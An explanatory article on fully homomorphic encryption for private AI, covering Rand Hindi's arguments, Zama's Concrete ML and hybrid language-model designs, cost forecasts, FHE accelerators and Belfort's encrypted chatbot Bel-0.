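# Rand Hindi's case for fully homomorphic encryption as the basis of private AI

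## What does Hindi say encryption can do for AI, and how would it work?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer run any calculation on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Cryptographers had wanted this since the 1970s and first learned how to build it in 2009. Rand Hindi, a French entrepreneur whose company Zama sells FHE tools, argues that private AI should be built on FHE. A person could ask a chatbot a question and get an answer without the company running the chatbot seeing either one.

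Hindi was interested in privacy before he became interested in encryption. He built a social network at 14, and in a podcast interview, Around The Coin's *The Future of Hardware and Software Integration*, he recalls that it felt wrong to see everybody's data just because he ran the site. After a doctorate in bioinformatics, he founded Snips, a Paris voice-assistant company. Its software was "private by design", which *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) defines as sending no user data to any remote location. The speaker company Sonos bought Snips in 2019, for $37.5 million according to CE Pro's *Sonos Acquires AI Voice Platform Snips for $37.5M*. By then Hindi had met Pascal Paillier, a cryptographer who had devised a way to add encrypted numbers in the 1990s, and the two founded Zama in early 2020.

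### The argument

Hindi made his case for encrypted language models in April 2023, in Zama's *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM*. A model trained only on public text can write a blog post or some code, but he argued that it becomes far more useful with private material, such as a person's message history or a company's internal documents. The user can put that material in the prompt, or the provider can fine-tune the model on it, which means training it a little further. Either way, the provider can read the material.

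Ordinary encryption doesn't prevent this. Nigel Smart, Zama's chief academic officer, told Fortune (2024) that companies encrypt data in transit and on disk but have to decrypt it to process it. The padlock in a browser's address bar means that the website can read the traffic but nobody between it and the user can. End-to-end encryption, such as Signal's and WhatsApp's, gives keys only to the sender and the recipient. That works between friends, but with a chatbot the recipient is the provider. In TechRadar's *This company believes to have the solution to ChatGPT privacy problems*, Paillier called encryption during processing the "third pillar" that had been missing for decades.

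One of Hindi's early examples of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), in Rust Foundation's *Member Spotlight* (2022), is a face-recognition firm that matches an encrypted photo against an encrypted passport without seeing either. This reduces how much users have to trust the server. Hindi said on Console's podcast episode *Homomorphic encryption* (2022) that people currently trust a server not to get hacked, not to give a government access and not to employ someone who snoops in the database. If the server never holds readable data, all of those failures expose only ciphertext (encrypted data). Jeremy Kun, who works on Google's FHE compiler, writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026) that unless somebody has cracked the cryptography, the computer running the program never gets even one bit of information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between.

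That guarantee covers only the server. The user's laptop still holds both the key and the plaintext (the unencrypted data). Hindi therefore overreached in June 2023 when, according to CPO Magazine's *Dr Rand Hindi*, he blamed the persistence of data breaches on the lack of encryption during processing. Thieves also copy unencrypted disks and trick people into typing passwords into fake pages. FHE would do little about the fake pages, but it would help a good deal with the disks, since the server would have no plaintext to store.

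### The encrypted chatbot

Hindi describes a private conversation with a language model in four steps:

1. The user's device encrypts the question, and any documents that go with it, under a secret key that only the user has.
2. The device sends the ciphertext to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model on the ciphertext and gets an encrypted answer, without decrypting anything along the way.
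4. The device receives the answer and decrypts it.

The provider also needs an evaluation key, which lets its server compute on the user's ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The model's weights can stay unencrypted on the provider's machines, so the provider doesn't have to share them either. When Hindi wrote this, it was a plan that he expected to become practical within five years. Another company, Belfort, now has a working preview called Bel-0. It runs an 8-billion-parameter model this way at about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second, by Belfort's own measurement (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*).

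For fine-tuning, the user would encrypt an entire dataset and the provider would adjust the model "blindly". Hindi describes this in one sentence, but it is much harder than the chatbot. Weights that depend on encrypted data are also encrypted under that user's key, so the provider can't reuse the tuned model for anyone else. Running the model also means multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying them by ordinary numbers. Paillier told TechRadar that encrypted training would probably come later.

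Another way to keep a prompt private is to run the model on the user's own device, as Snips did. Hindi doesn't consider this option in his 2023 post, which is about models that run at a provider. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) write in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that it won't always work, because providers may not release their weights and many users lack the computing power.

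Another is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that decrypts and processes data where the machine's operator can't access it. In 2022, Console asked Hindi whether FHE competed with "confidential computing", the cloud companies' term for this kind of protection. He answered that FHE was one technique within confidential computing and would come to dominate it, as deep learning had come to dominate AI. He was harsher around the turn of 2026, when he told Around The Coin that a rival technology had been "completely broken" and that Intel itself advised against using it for blockchains. The technology's name is missing from the podcast's transcript, but the mention of Intel suggests he meant enclaves.

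Zama still uses hardware enclaves. Its main product now hides balances and payments on public blockchains, and thirteen organisations share the decryption key. A chatbot user who keeps her own key would not need this arrangement. In Bankless' *The Holy Grail of Crypto Privacy* (2025), Hindi said that all thirteen organisations must run their software inside enclaves to make the key harder to steal. So he seems to accept enclaves as an extra protection, but not as the only one.

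Hindi wants the browser to handle the encryption without the user noticing. He proposes "HTTPZ", with the Z standing for zero trust, as the successor to HTTPS, which itself followed the unencrypted HTTP. HTTPS encrypts data in transit, but the website can read everything it receives because it shares a key with the browser. With HTTPZ, the browser would create and keep the FHE keys, and the website would compute on the data while it stayed encrypted. In the 2023 post, Hindi predicts that "nobody will care about privacy anymore", because the design will guarantee privacy.

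Hindi compares private AI to encrypted messaging. He told Bankless that people sent unencrypted text messages for decades without complaint, but wouldn't go back once encrypted apps offered the same service. Encrypting a text message takes very little computation, though, while computing on ciphertexts takes a great deal, so the comparison works only if FHE becomes much more efficient. Hindi also told Around The Coin that Zama turned to blockchains because customers there wanted the technology badly, while people who use cloud services and AI mostly trust Google already. For confidential AI and advertising, he said, "there's just no demand". This doesn't refute the idea of privacy by default, which never relied on users asking for it, but somebody other than the user has to want to pay.

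### Computing on numbers that stay hidden

The mathematics starts from a simple formula. To encrypt a small whole number m, compute

b = a·s + Δm + e (mod q)

Here s is the secret key, and a is a random number chosen anew for each encryption. The noise, e, is a small random error. Δ (delta) is a scaling factor that makes the message large enough to be distinguished from the noise, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q, as on a clock with q hours. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Anyone who knows s can recover the message m by subtracting a·s from b, which leaves Δm + e, then dividing by Δ and rounding to the nearest whole number.

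With q = 64, Δ = 8 and s = 5, messages can range from 0 to 7. Encrypting 2 with a = 11 and e = 1 gives b = 55 + 16 + 1 = 72, which is 8 on the 64-hour clock, so the ciphertext is (11, 8). Encrypting 3 with a = 20 and e = 2 gives b = 100 + 24 + 2 = 126, which is 62 on the clock, so the ciphertext is (20, 62).

A server with no information about s can now add the two pairs, number by number, to get (31, 70), or (31, 6) on the clock. The key holder decrypts this by computing 6 − 31 × 5 = −149, which is 43 on the clock. Dividing 43 by 8 gives 5.375, which rounds to 5, the sum of 2 and 3. Kun (2026), in *CKKS — Addition and Multiplication*, shows the same regrouping for a full-size scheme, where the masks, the messages and the errors are each added together.

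The errors, or noise, can add up until the decrypted answer is wrong. The 43 consists of 40 for the message and 3 for the noise, and rounding removes a noise of 3 but not of 4. Suppose the server adds another ciphertext, an encryption of 0 with a noise of 1. The answer should still be 5, but the key holder now gets 44, and 44 divided by 8 is 5.5, which rounds up to 6.

Multiplication increases the noise more than addition does. The two ciphertexts hide 17 (16 plus noise of 1) and 26 (24 plus noise of 2). Multiplying them on a clock large enough to hold the product gives 442. The scaling factor is now 8 × 8 = 64, and 442 divided by 64 is about 6.9, so 2 times 3 comes out as 7 instead of 6. The noise is 58, compared with 3 after the addition, mostly because each message has multiplied the other's noise.

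Without noise, an eavesdropper who knew that the first ciphertext hid a 2 could find the key, because the equation would have only one solution on the clock, s = 5. With the noise of 1, the same calculation gives 40, which is wrong. The toy scheme is still not secure, since anyone could try all 64 possible keys. Real schemes use keys made of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Finding such a key from many noisy equations of this type is a problem known as learning with errors (LWE), which is part of the mathematics of lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

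So "privacy by mathematics" depends on the assumption that LWE is hard, which recently became slightly less certain. In December 2025 Hindi told Bankless that even a quantum computer could not decrypt FHE data. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, that attacks some versions of LWE built on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that attacking current encryption standards this way would take far more resources than is practical, and reports no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

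The attack gains its advantage as the polynomials behind the lattice get longer. The standards use lengths of 256 to 1,024, which are much too short for the attack to matter, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. FHE schemes commonly use the same family of polynomials at greater lengths, up to tens of thousands, so the standards' safety doesn't automatically extend to them. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, says in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that threatening today's deployed systems would take quantum resources of "astronomical proportions". Hindi's flat "cannot" is now too strong, although nobody has a practical attack.

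### Cleaning up the noise

For thirty years, encrypted computation was limited to short, simple calculations, either by noise or by the lack of a scheme that could both add and multiply. In 2009 Craig Gentry, an IBM cryptographer, found a solution called bootstrapping. Decryption is a calculation, a subtraction followed by rounding, so a server can run it on encrypted data if it has an encrypted copy of the secret key, which the user includes in the evaluation key. The result is a new ciphertext of the same message. The rounding, done under encryption, removes the old noise, and the procedure adds only a fixed amount of new noise. As long as each round of bootstrapping leaves the noise low enough for at least one more operation, the computation can continue indefinitely.

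Bootstrapping is also slow, so Zama uses programmable bootstrapping (PBS), which performs a useful computation during the same step. As Hindi describes it, PBS takes a noisy encryption of x and returns a clean encryption of f(x), where f is any function the developer chooses.

The server does this with a lookup table, which has an entry at each of the 64 positions on the toy example's clock. The eight positions from 36 to 43 all decode to 5, so they hold f(5), the eight before them hold f(4), and so on round the dial. The server turns the dial by the encrypted amount b − a·s, without learning how far it has turned, and takes the entry that arrives at the top. (Real schemes also have to handle a complication with signs.) If f leaves every number unchanged, this is plain bootstrapping. If f subtracts 3 and replaces anything negative with 0, the ciphertext of 5 becomes a clean ciphertext of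 2. Neural networks apply functions of this kind, called activation functions, after each round of sums.

PBS provided a much more direct way to compare two encrypted values. Hindi told Console that nobody could compare them before PBS, but that can't be right as stated, because a scheme that can run any circuit can run one that compares numbers.

Every extra bit in the message doubles the number of entries in the table, so Hindi tells developers to use 4 bits wherever 4 are enough. Machine-learning models normally use real numbers, which developers first have to convert to small integers, a step called quantization. They also have to avoid "if" statements, because the server can't see the condition and so has to compute every branch.

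TFHE, the scheme Zama uses, works this way on small integers, with a PBS wherever the program needs a function. It gives exact answers and suits comparisons, decision rules and anything else that fits in a small table. Its weakness is large neural networks, because they apply functions to an enormous number of values and TFHE needs a separate PBS for each one.

CKKS, the other scheme that matters for AI, packs a long list of real numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once, which suits the big matrix multiplications in a language model. The results are approximate, with the noise treated as one more rounding error. Its basic operations are addition, multiplication and shifting the list along, with no lookup table, so every other function has to be expressed as a polynomial. Lim and colleagues give the example of softmax, the function a language model uses to turn scores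 into proportions. Softmax needs exponentials, which CKKS can approximate by squaring a number seven or eight times in a row, and then a division, which takes several more multiplications. Each multiplication in a chain uses up one of the ciphertext's limited "levels", and when they run out the server must bootstrap.

Running a language model takes a very long chain of operations, so bootstrapping often takes the most computation there too. Still, one CKKS bootstrap refreshes a whole list of numbers, and most researchers who build encrypted language models have chosen CKKS. Zama stayed with TFHE, and Hindi's 2023 cost estimate for an encrypted chatbot is a count of PBS operations.

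## What can Zama's Concrete ML run on encrypted data?

Concrete ML is Zama's open-source Python library for converting machine-learning models to run on encrypted data. Its commands closely follow scikit-learn, the standard Python toolkit for simple models, so developers don't need to know cryptography. It runs simple models exactly and can also run small neural networks, though slowly. For language models, it encrypts only part of the computation, and the user's machine does the rest.

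### One model from start to finish

The README for version 1.6.1 (2024), Zama's *Concrete ML*, goes through a logistic regression, one of the simplest models there is. The model multiplies each of 30 input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. In a real deployment the steps would be:

1. The developer trains the model on ordinary, unencrypted data (80 made-up examples in the README).
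2. Concrete ML quantizes the model, here to 8 bits, so that it uses only whole numbers.
3. Concrete ML compiles the model to a TFHE program. It uses sample inputs to work out how large the numbers can get at each step, and picks encryption settings with enough room for them.
4. The user's device generates the keys and sends the server the evaluation key.
5. The device quantizes and encrypts the user's 30 numbers.
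6. The server computes the weighted sum on the ciphertexts.
7. The device decrypts the total and turns it into a probability.

The encrypted model put all 20 test examples in the same class as the unencrypted one. Both runs used the quantized model, so this shows only that encryption added no errors. Quantizing the model can still reduce its accuracy.

Suppose one of the inputs is a yearly income between 0 and 255,000 euros. With 8 bits there are 256 values, so each step is 1,000 euros and an income of 42,300 becomes 42. With 3 bits there are only eight values, so each step is about 36,400 euros and all incomes between roughly 18,200 and 54,600 become 1.

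Concrete ML also has other linear models (Lasso, Ridge and ElasticNet), decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small trees. Developers can use their own PyTorch or Keras neural networks, as long as every number in the calculation fits in 16 bits, Zama's stated limit for version 1.2. Stoian says in *Zama Concrete ML* that outside developers have used Zama's libraries to match encrypted songs against a database, as Shazam does with unencrypted ones, and to analyse ancestry from encrypted DNA.

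### Cheap sums and expensive decisions

Logistic regression is easy to run on encrypted data because the server only has to add encrypted numbers and multiply them by weights it knows. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known whole number works like repeated addition. Tripling the toy ciphertext (11, 8), which encrypts 2, gives (33, 24), which the key holder decrypts to 6. The noise also triples, from 1 to 3, so the compiler must account for the size of the weights when it chooses the encryption settings.

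Almost everything else needs programmable bootstrapping (PBS), the slow table lookup that also reduces the noise. A decision tree, for example, runs a series of tests such as whether income is above 40,000, and each result determines the next test. Since the results are encrypted and the server can't use them to choose a branch, Frery, Stoian and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Tree-Based Inference with TFHE*, have it run every test in the tree at once, with a PBS for each. The server then adds up the results along each path and uses another PBS per endpoint to check whether the total matches that path. Exactly one endpoint matches, and the server returns its value while the identity of that endpoint stays encrypted. A full tree with three levels of tests takes seven PBS for the tests and eight for the endpoints, whereas an unencrypted tree would need only three comparisons.

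The number of bits matters a great deal because each extra bit doubles the size of the table. In *Tree-based models*, Zama reports a test on a dataset of spam emails and finds that 5 or 6 bits are usually enough to match ordinary XGBoost. With 4 bits or fewer, the model runs fast but may lose accuracy. Zama also recommends shallow trees, because each new level can double the number of questions.

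Neural networks are harder because every artificial neuron needs a PBS for its activation function. In *Deep Neural Networks for Encrypted Inference with TFHE*, Stoian, Frery and colleagues (2023) fold the activation and the steps around it into a single table, so each neuron needs only one lookup. They train the network with 2-bit weights and activations, which works better than rounding a trained network to 2 bits. Adding up many products still produces sums that need more than 2 bits, so they also remove some connections to keep the sums small.

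The results come from tests on an eight-core Intel i7-11800H, a laptop processor. The digits in the table are handwritten and come from the MNIST dataset. The photos are small colour images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

| Network | Task | Bits needed for the largest number | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Digits | 6 | 92.2% | 31 seconds |
| 3 layers | Digits | 7 | 96.5% | 77 seconds |
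| 3 layers | Digits | 8 | 97.1% | 5 minutes |
| 6 layers, convolutional | Digits | 8 | 98.7% | 85 minutes |
| 9 layers, convolutional | Photos | 13 | 87.5% | 5 hours (estimate) |

The accuracy is the same with and without encryption, because the researchers set the chance of a wrong lookup very low, for example to one in a million for a whole run. The problem is that encryption makes the networks slow. Without it, any of them would classify an image in a small fraction of a second. Going from 6 bits to 8 made the three-layer network about five percentage points more accurate, but it took nearly ten times as long to run.

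The library has become much faster since. In the 2024 README, Zama reports about 4 minutes per photo for a nine-layer network with 88.7% accuracy, but does not name the hardware. One improvement was to round encrypted values before the lookup, which makes the table smaller. Zama's *Concrete ML v1.1.0* reported a speedup of up to 20 times from its new optimization tools.

### Parts of a language model

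In August 2023 Zama demonstrated encryption on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Hugging Face's *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE* (2023) describes how Zama ran one of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the parts of the model where each token draws on the tokens before it, on encrypted data. The user's machine starts running the model, encrypts the values that go into the chosen head and sends them to the server. The server computes the head's output on the ciphertexts and sends it back. The user's machine then decrypts it and runs everything else unencrypted, including the other 143 heads, so the prompt stays private but the user needs nearly the whole model.

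With 4-bit numbers, the model kept 96% of its original accuracy on about 80 sentences. It continued the prompt "Cryptography is a" with "very important part of the security of your computer". With too few bits, it continued the same prompt with "great way to learn about the world around you".

That single head needed 11,622 PBS for six tokens. Attention multiplies encrypted values by each other, and the number of multiplications grows with the square of the text's length. Zama later made the demonstration faster. Its project page, *Secure Large Language Models Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, gives times of 166 seconds for one head and about 14 minutes for a full attention block of 12 heads, both for eight tokens on a 196-core Amazon machine. GPT-2 has 12 such blocks, so at that speed attention alone would take almost three hours per token produced.

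Zama acknowledges in *Hybrid models* that running a whole model in FHE can be too slow, and offers a way to split the model between the user and the server. Its *Hybrid Large Language Models to Improve On-Premise Deployments with Concrete ML* reports a test of this on phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, using two 64-core machines. The server held one attention layer, about 1% of the weights, and the user's machine ran the rest. Each token took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds when one machine ran everything unencrypted. Sending data back and forth took 1 of those 2.5 seconds, because the encrypted form of a single token's 2,048 numbers took up 20 megabytes.

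The server does much more of the computation in the current version. According to Zama's *Inference*, it runs all the linear layers, which multiply encrypted values by known weights, while the user's machine handles attention and the activation functions. The server therefore does only arithmetic that takes relatively little computation, but the user's machine has to decrypt, compute and encrypt again between layers. Zama has also reduced the encrypted data to about four times the size of the plaintext. A Llama model with a billion parameters exchanges around 18 megabytes per token, and GPT-2 around 2.2. On machines Zama doesn't name, GPT-2 takes about 11 seconds per token with a graphics processor (GPU) and about 300 without one.

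A user who could run the whole model on her own computer would already have complete privacy. In that case, the hybrid design mostly benefits the provider, who can keep some of the weights secret and count the tokens each customer generates. A user with a weak computer can also hand some of the computation to the provider.

The protection for the weights is weaker than it looks, because the user can see each linear layer's inputs and outputs. If she sends a list with a 1 followed by all 0s, the layer returns the weights for the first input, apart from rounding and any constants it adds. About 2,048 queries like this would reveal all the weights of a layer with 2,048 inputs. The server couldn't detect this because it can't read the queries. Zama warns developers about model-stealing attacks and tells them to choose carefully which parts to put on the server.

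### Fine-tuning on encrypted data

Zama has also built a form of encrypted fine-tuning that uses a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million numbers, while two thin matrices of 2,048 by 8 have about 33,000 in total, less than 1% as many.

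The small matrices and the unencrypted training examples stay on the user's machine. That machine encrypts the values that must pass through the large matrices, and the server multiplies them by the original weights and returns the encrypted results. According to Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8*, the user's machine also does the gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the small matrices by which the model learns.

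Unlike in Hindi's 2023 plan, the provider doesn't adjust anything, and the user ends up with a readable set of extra weights. This also mostly avoids multiplying ciphertexts together. But the user needs a machine that can take part in every training step.

For version 1.8, in January 2025, Zama reported that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 tokens took around 70 hours on a network of 100 consumer GPUs, at an estimated cost of $500. That is about four GPU-minutes per token. Zama expected later releases to be four times as fast. Three months later, Zama's *Concrete ML v1.9* reported "up to 64 tokens/second" on one desktop GPU, with a Llama model an eighth of the size. Per GPU, this is about 16,000 times the earlier rate, and the smaller model explains only a small part of the difference. Zama credits "performance optimizations" without saying what they were, so the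 older figure is a safer guide to how much GPU time encrypted fine-tuning takes.

None of these designs is the chatbot Hindi described, where the user's device only encrypts and decrypts. In February 2026, a user called outofstep58 asked on Zama's forum how to use the library with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (*Using concrete-ml with vllm*). Jordan Frery, the Zama researcher behind the work on trees, replied that FHE "is not ready to run LLM models today" and that a single token could easily take hours. His reply is too pessimistic about FHE in general, given Belfort's two tokens per second, but it is a fair description of Concrete ML.

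### From AI to blockchains

Version 1.9 of Concrete ML came out in April 2025 and was still the latest a year later, according to *concrete-ml*, a page on the software package tracker DepScope. A user who had read about a version 1.10 asked for it on the forum, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, because every attempt to install it produced 1.9.0. Work on the code continued for some months. Exceeds AI, which automatically summarises programmers' contributions, lists new speed tests for image recognition and Llama fine-tuning in October 2025. People were still answering questions on the forum in early 2026. Zama seems to be maintaining the library without developing it much further.

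Most of the company's visible work is now on blockchains. In October 2024 Zama released a new version of Concrete ML and announced a system for running confidential smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) directly on Ethereum (Zama, 2024). On 30 March 2026 Zama had 77 code repositories on GitHub, and eight of the ten most recently updated were for blockchain products. Concrete ML wasn't among the ten, although Zama still displayed it at the top of its GitHub page and described itself as working on "blockchain and AI". Recent updates are only a rough measure of how a company divides its effort, but this pattern fits with the lack of new releases.

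Hindi attributed the shift to demand. A public blockchain shows every balance to everyone, so its users can't choose to trust one company with their data. Anyone can use Concrete ML for research, but Zama has patented its technology and requires companies to buy a licence before they use it commercially. The price may also discourage AI companies from experimenting.

Blockchains also suit TFHE better than language models do. A confidential payment has to check that the sender has enough money, subtract the amount from one balance and add it to another. That takes a few exact operations on whole numbers, while one attention head in GPT-2 needed thousands of lookups for six tokens.

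Zama has also designed an FHE accelerator, a circuit to speed up these operations, but Concrete ML can't use it. When Seoyoon_Jang asked in *Concrete-ML to tfhe-hpu-backend* how to run a trained model on the accelerator, the advice was to rewrite the model in TFHE-rs, Zama's lower-level library.

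## How did Hindi arrive at five years, and how is the forecast doing?

In a 2023 post, Hindi estimated that one encrypted token would cost $5,000 and expected the cost to fall to about a cent within five years. Menting (2023), an analyst at ABI Research, discussed the post on 25 April 2023, so the five years run out around April 2028. By late 2026 a token did cost roughly a cent, which is still a very high price, but neither the hardware nor the encryption scheme was the one he was counting on.

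### The arithmetic

In his post for Zama, Hindi estimated that an average-sized language model would need up to 1 billion PBS (TFHE's slow table lookups) per token. A modern processor could do about 200 a second, and each second cost $0.001. One token would take a processor 5 million seconds, or 58 days, and cost $5,000. He thought encrypted AI would make economic sense at $0.01 per token, which required a 500,000-fold improvement.

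He expected it to come from three places:

- Compressed models would need at least 2 times less computation.
- Better cryptography would make FHE at least 5 times faster within five years.
- FHE accelerators would bring a 1,000-fold speedup with a first generation planned for 2025, and up to 10,000-fold with a second.

According to the post, FHE had become 20 times faster in the previous three years. At that pace it would become about 150 times faster in five years, so the forecast depended almost entirely on chips that companies were still designing. Menting noted that FHE developers controlled neither the hardware nor model compression.

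The three gains also fall short of the target. With the second generation of chips, they multiply to a gain of 100,000 times, which leaves 50 seconds of accelerator time per token. Hindi wrote that "about 5" accelerators would be enough to run an encrypted model, but five would take ten seconds per token. Generating one token per second would take 50 accelerators.

Hindi probably got his factor of 5 by dividing 500,000 by 100,000. But that factor is a difference in cost, and adding machines can't reduce it, because five machines finish in a fifth of the time but cost five times as much per hour. His processor cost $3.60 an hour. An accelerator at the same hourly price would produce tokens at $0.05 each, and would have to cost $0.72 an hour to bring that down to $0.01.

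A factor of five doesn't matter much in an estimate this rough, especially since Hindi gave two of the gains as minimums. His target of $0.01 per token is a bigger problem, because at that price a million tokens cost $10,000 and a 400-token answer costs $4. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) gives 5.6 million tokens per dollar for an ordinary, unencrypted 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 18 cents per million. Hindi's "economically viable" price is 56,000 times that. Hardly anyone would pay $4 per answer to chat, though a law firm might pay it to ask about a confidential contract.

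### The chips

The first generation of accelerators arrived close to schedule, at least as a prototype. In February 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, an FHE chip it had spent five years developing under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Heracles and the FHE Hardware Race*, a blog post from the following month, the chip ran seven basic FHE operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as an Intel Xeon server processor. In the public demonstration, a voter checked an encrypted ballot against an encrypted database, which took 15 milliseconds on the Xeon and 14 microseconds on Heracles.

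So Hindi's prediction of a 1,000-fold speedup was good for single operations. Running a language model is harder, because the chip also has to move enormous amounts of data. Heracles has 48 gigabytes of memory, and the evaluation keys for one user of Belfort's encrypted chatbot take up about 45 gigabytes. At the time of the blog post, Intel had announced no plan to sell the chip.

Among other companies, Niobium had signed a deal worth about $6.9 million to prepare its accelerator for manufacture by Samsung. Optalysys, which does part of the calculation with light, expected a product in two to three years. Belfort had unveiled an accelerator in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). In the same month, Cornami (2025), a chip company whose scientists include Craig Gentry, and the startup DESILO announced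 that they had deployed an encrypted language model. They promised "near plaintext speeds" but gave no figure that readers could compare with other systems.

Meanwhile researchers were getting large speedups from graphics processors (GPUs), which anyone can rent. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-2 on encrypted data more than 200 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. *Cerium* (Sullivan, 2025) describes software that spreads FHE across several GPUs and matches the performance of CraterLake, an academic design for a dedicated FHE chip. The software does a CKKS bootstrap in 7.5 milliseconds. Sullivan works for NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, but the software is open source, so others can check the result.

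### Reading a prompt, then writing an answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. Many encrypted systems had handled only the first step. Cerium, for example, processes a prompt with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 43 seconds. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of the same model on one GPU, with a 128-token input.

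Long prompts take especially large amounts of computation because attention compares each token with every earlier one, and the result is encrypted if either token is. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation by encrypting only the end of the prompt. Their system takes up to 4,096 tokens and encrypts the last 128, so the user has to put everything confidential there. A full-length prompt then needs about a sixteenth as many encrypted comparisons as it would if it were fully encrypted, and most of those take less computation because one of the two tokens is unencrypted.

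They also had to deal with a few unusually large numbers that appear inside language models. CKKS needs longer polynomials to handle a wider range of inputs, and longer polynomials take more computation. They partly solved this by rotating the data, which spreads a large value over many positions. For instance, a rotation can turn the list 0, 0, 0, 10 into 5, −5, −5, 5. This halves the largest value and loses no information, because the model can undo the rotation later.

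In January 2026 this system took 33 seconds per output token on eight RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards. In slides for the FHE.org conference the same year, Park and colleagues reported 15 seconds for the first token and one second for each token after that on eight newer RTX 5090s. They describe the first-token time as nine times faster than Cerium, based on an earlier Cerium result of 134 seconds. It is about three times faster than Cerium's 43 seconds.

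Writing the answer raises another problem, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next one and the server can't see which token it has chosen. The server can instead send the model's scores to the user's device, which decrypts them, picks the token, encrypts it and sends it back. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, calculate that a user would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2 this way, while the server would save only 2.2% of its running time.

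Their system, AR-HE, keeps the whole process on the server:

1. The server computes an encrypted list with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. The entry for the best-scoring token is 1 and all the others are 0.
2. It multiplies this list by its own unencrypted table of vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Everything but the chosen token's vector disappears.
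3. It adds that vector, still encrypted, to the text so far and runs the model again.

AR-HE runs the smallest version of GPT-2 on one H100, a data-centre GPU. It takes 4,630 seconds to read the prompt, then 544 seconds per token. Before Kanpak and Unat optimised it, each token took 4,715 seconds on the same GPU. Much of the improvement came from storing encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, which alone reduced the number of bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072.

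Hindi estimated a billion PBS. His "average-sized" model would be much larger than this GPT-2, but the counts also differ because a PBS handles one encrypted number, while each of these CKKS bootstraps refreshes up to 16,384. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on the H100, or about 22 microseconds per number when the ciphertext is full. Hindi's rate of 200 PBS a second works out to 5,000 microseconds per number. Part of that difference comes from the GPU and from the extra work a PBS does on each number, but much of it comes from packing many numbers into each ciphertext.

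### Bel-0

Belfort released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B with the original weights on eight B200s, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs a generation newer than the H100. It uses CKKS, and the server does everything under encryption, including choosing each token. All measurements below are Belfort's own.

The first token arrives after 4.8 seconds, and the rest follow at 1.7 per second (rounded up to two in the launch announcement), so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Faisal reports that Belfort compared Bel-0 with the unencrypted model on 1,000 prompts and found different tokens in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 of 304,061. The approximations in CKKS therefore have very little effect here.

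According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, a prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513, because the encrypted record of earlier tokens has to stay in GPU memory and grows with each new one. For the same reason, Bel-0 can't remember the previous question, so each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer. It also serves only one user at a time.

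The preview isn't private, either. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, writes in the launch announcement that only the user holds the key, which is true of the design but not of the public preview. He does say people should use the preview with test data only. Belfort says testers have also run the system with their own keys.

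The reason for sharing a key is that the server needs a separate set of evaluation keys, about 45 gigabytes, for every secret key. Generating a set takes about an hour, and uploading it would take another hour at 100 megabits per second. A user would do this only once, but a service with 1,000 separate keys would need to store 45 terabytes. After the upload, traffic is light. A question and a 100-token answer total about 1.4 megabytes, whereas Zama's hybrid design exchanges about 18 megabytes for every token, even with a much smaller Llama model.

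Even with separate keys, the server would still see when a request arrives, where it comes from and how large it is. The user also gets no proof that the server ran the right model, though Belfort points out that ordinary cloud AI services don't offer one either.

### Was it the first?

Belfort calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data, and the first to get past one token per second. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had already counted 20 CKKS systems for language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Only a fifth of the systems they surveyed ran an unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted, however, and a system can meet both conditions without writing an answer. The closest rivals with published speeds are these:

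| System | Model | GPUs | Encrypted part of the prompt | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens | 33 seconds |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 slides | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 5090 | Last 128 tokens | 1 second |
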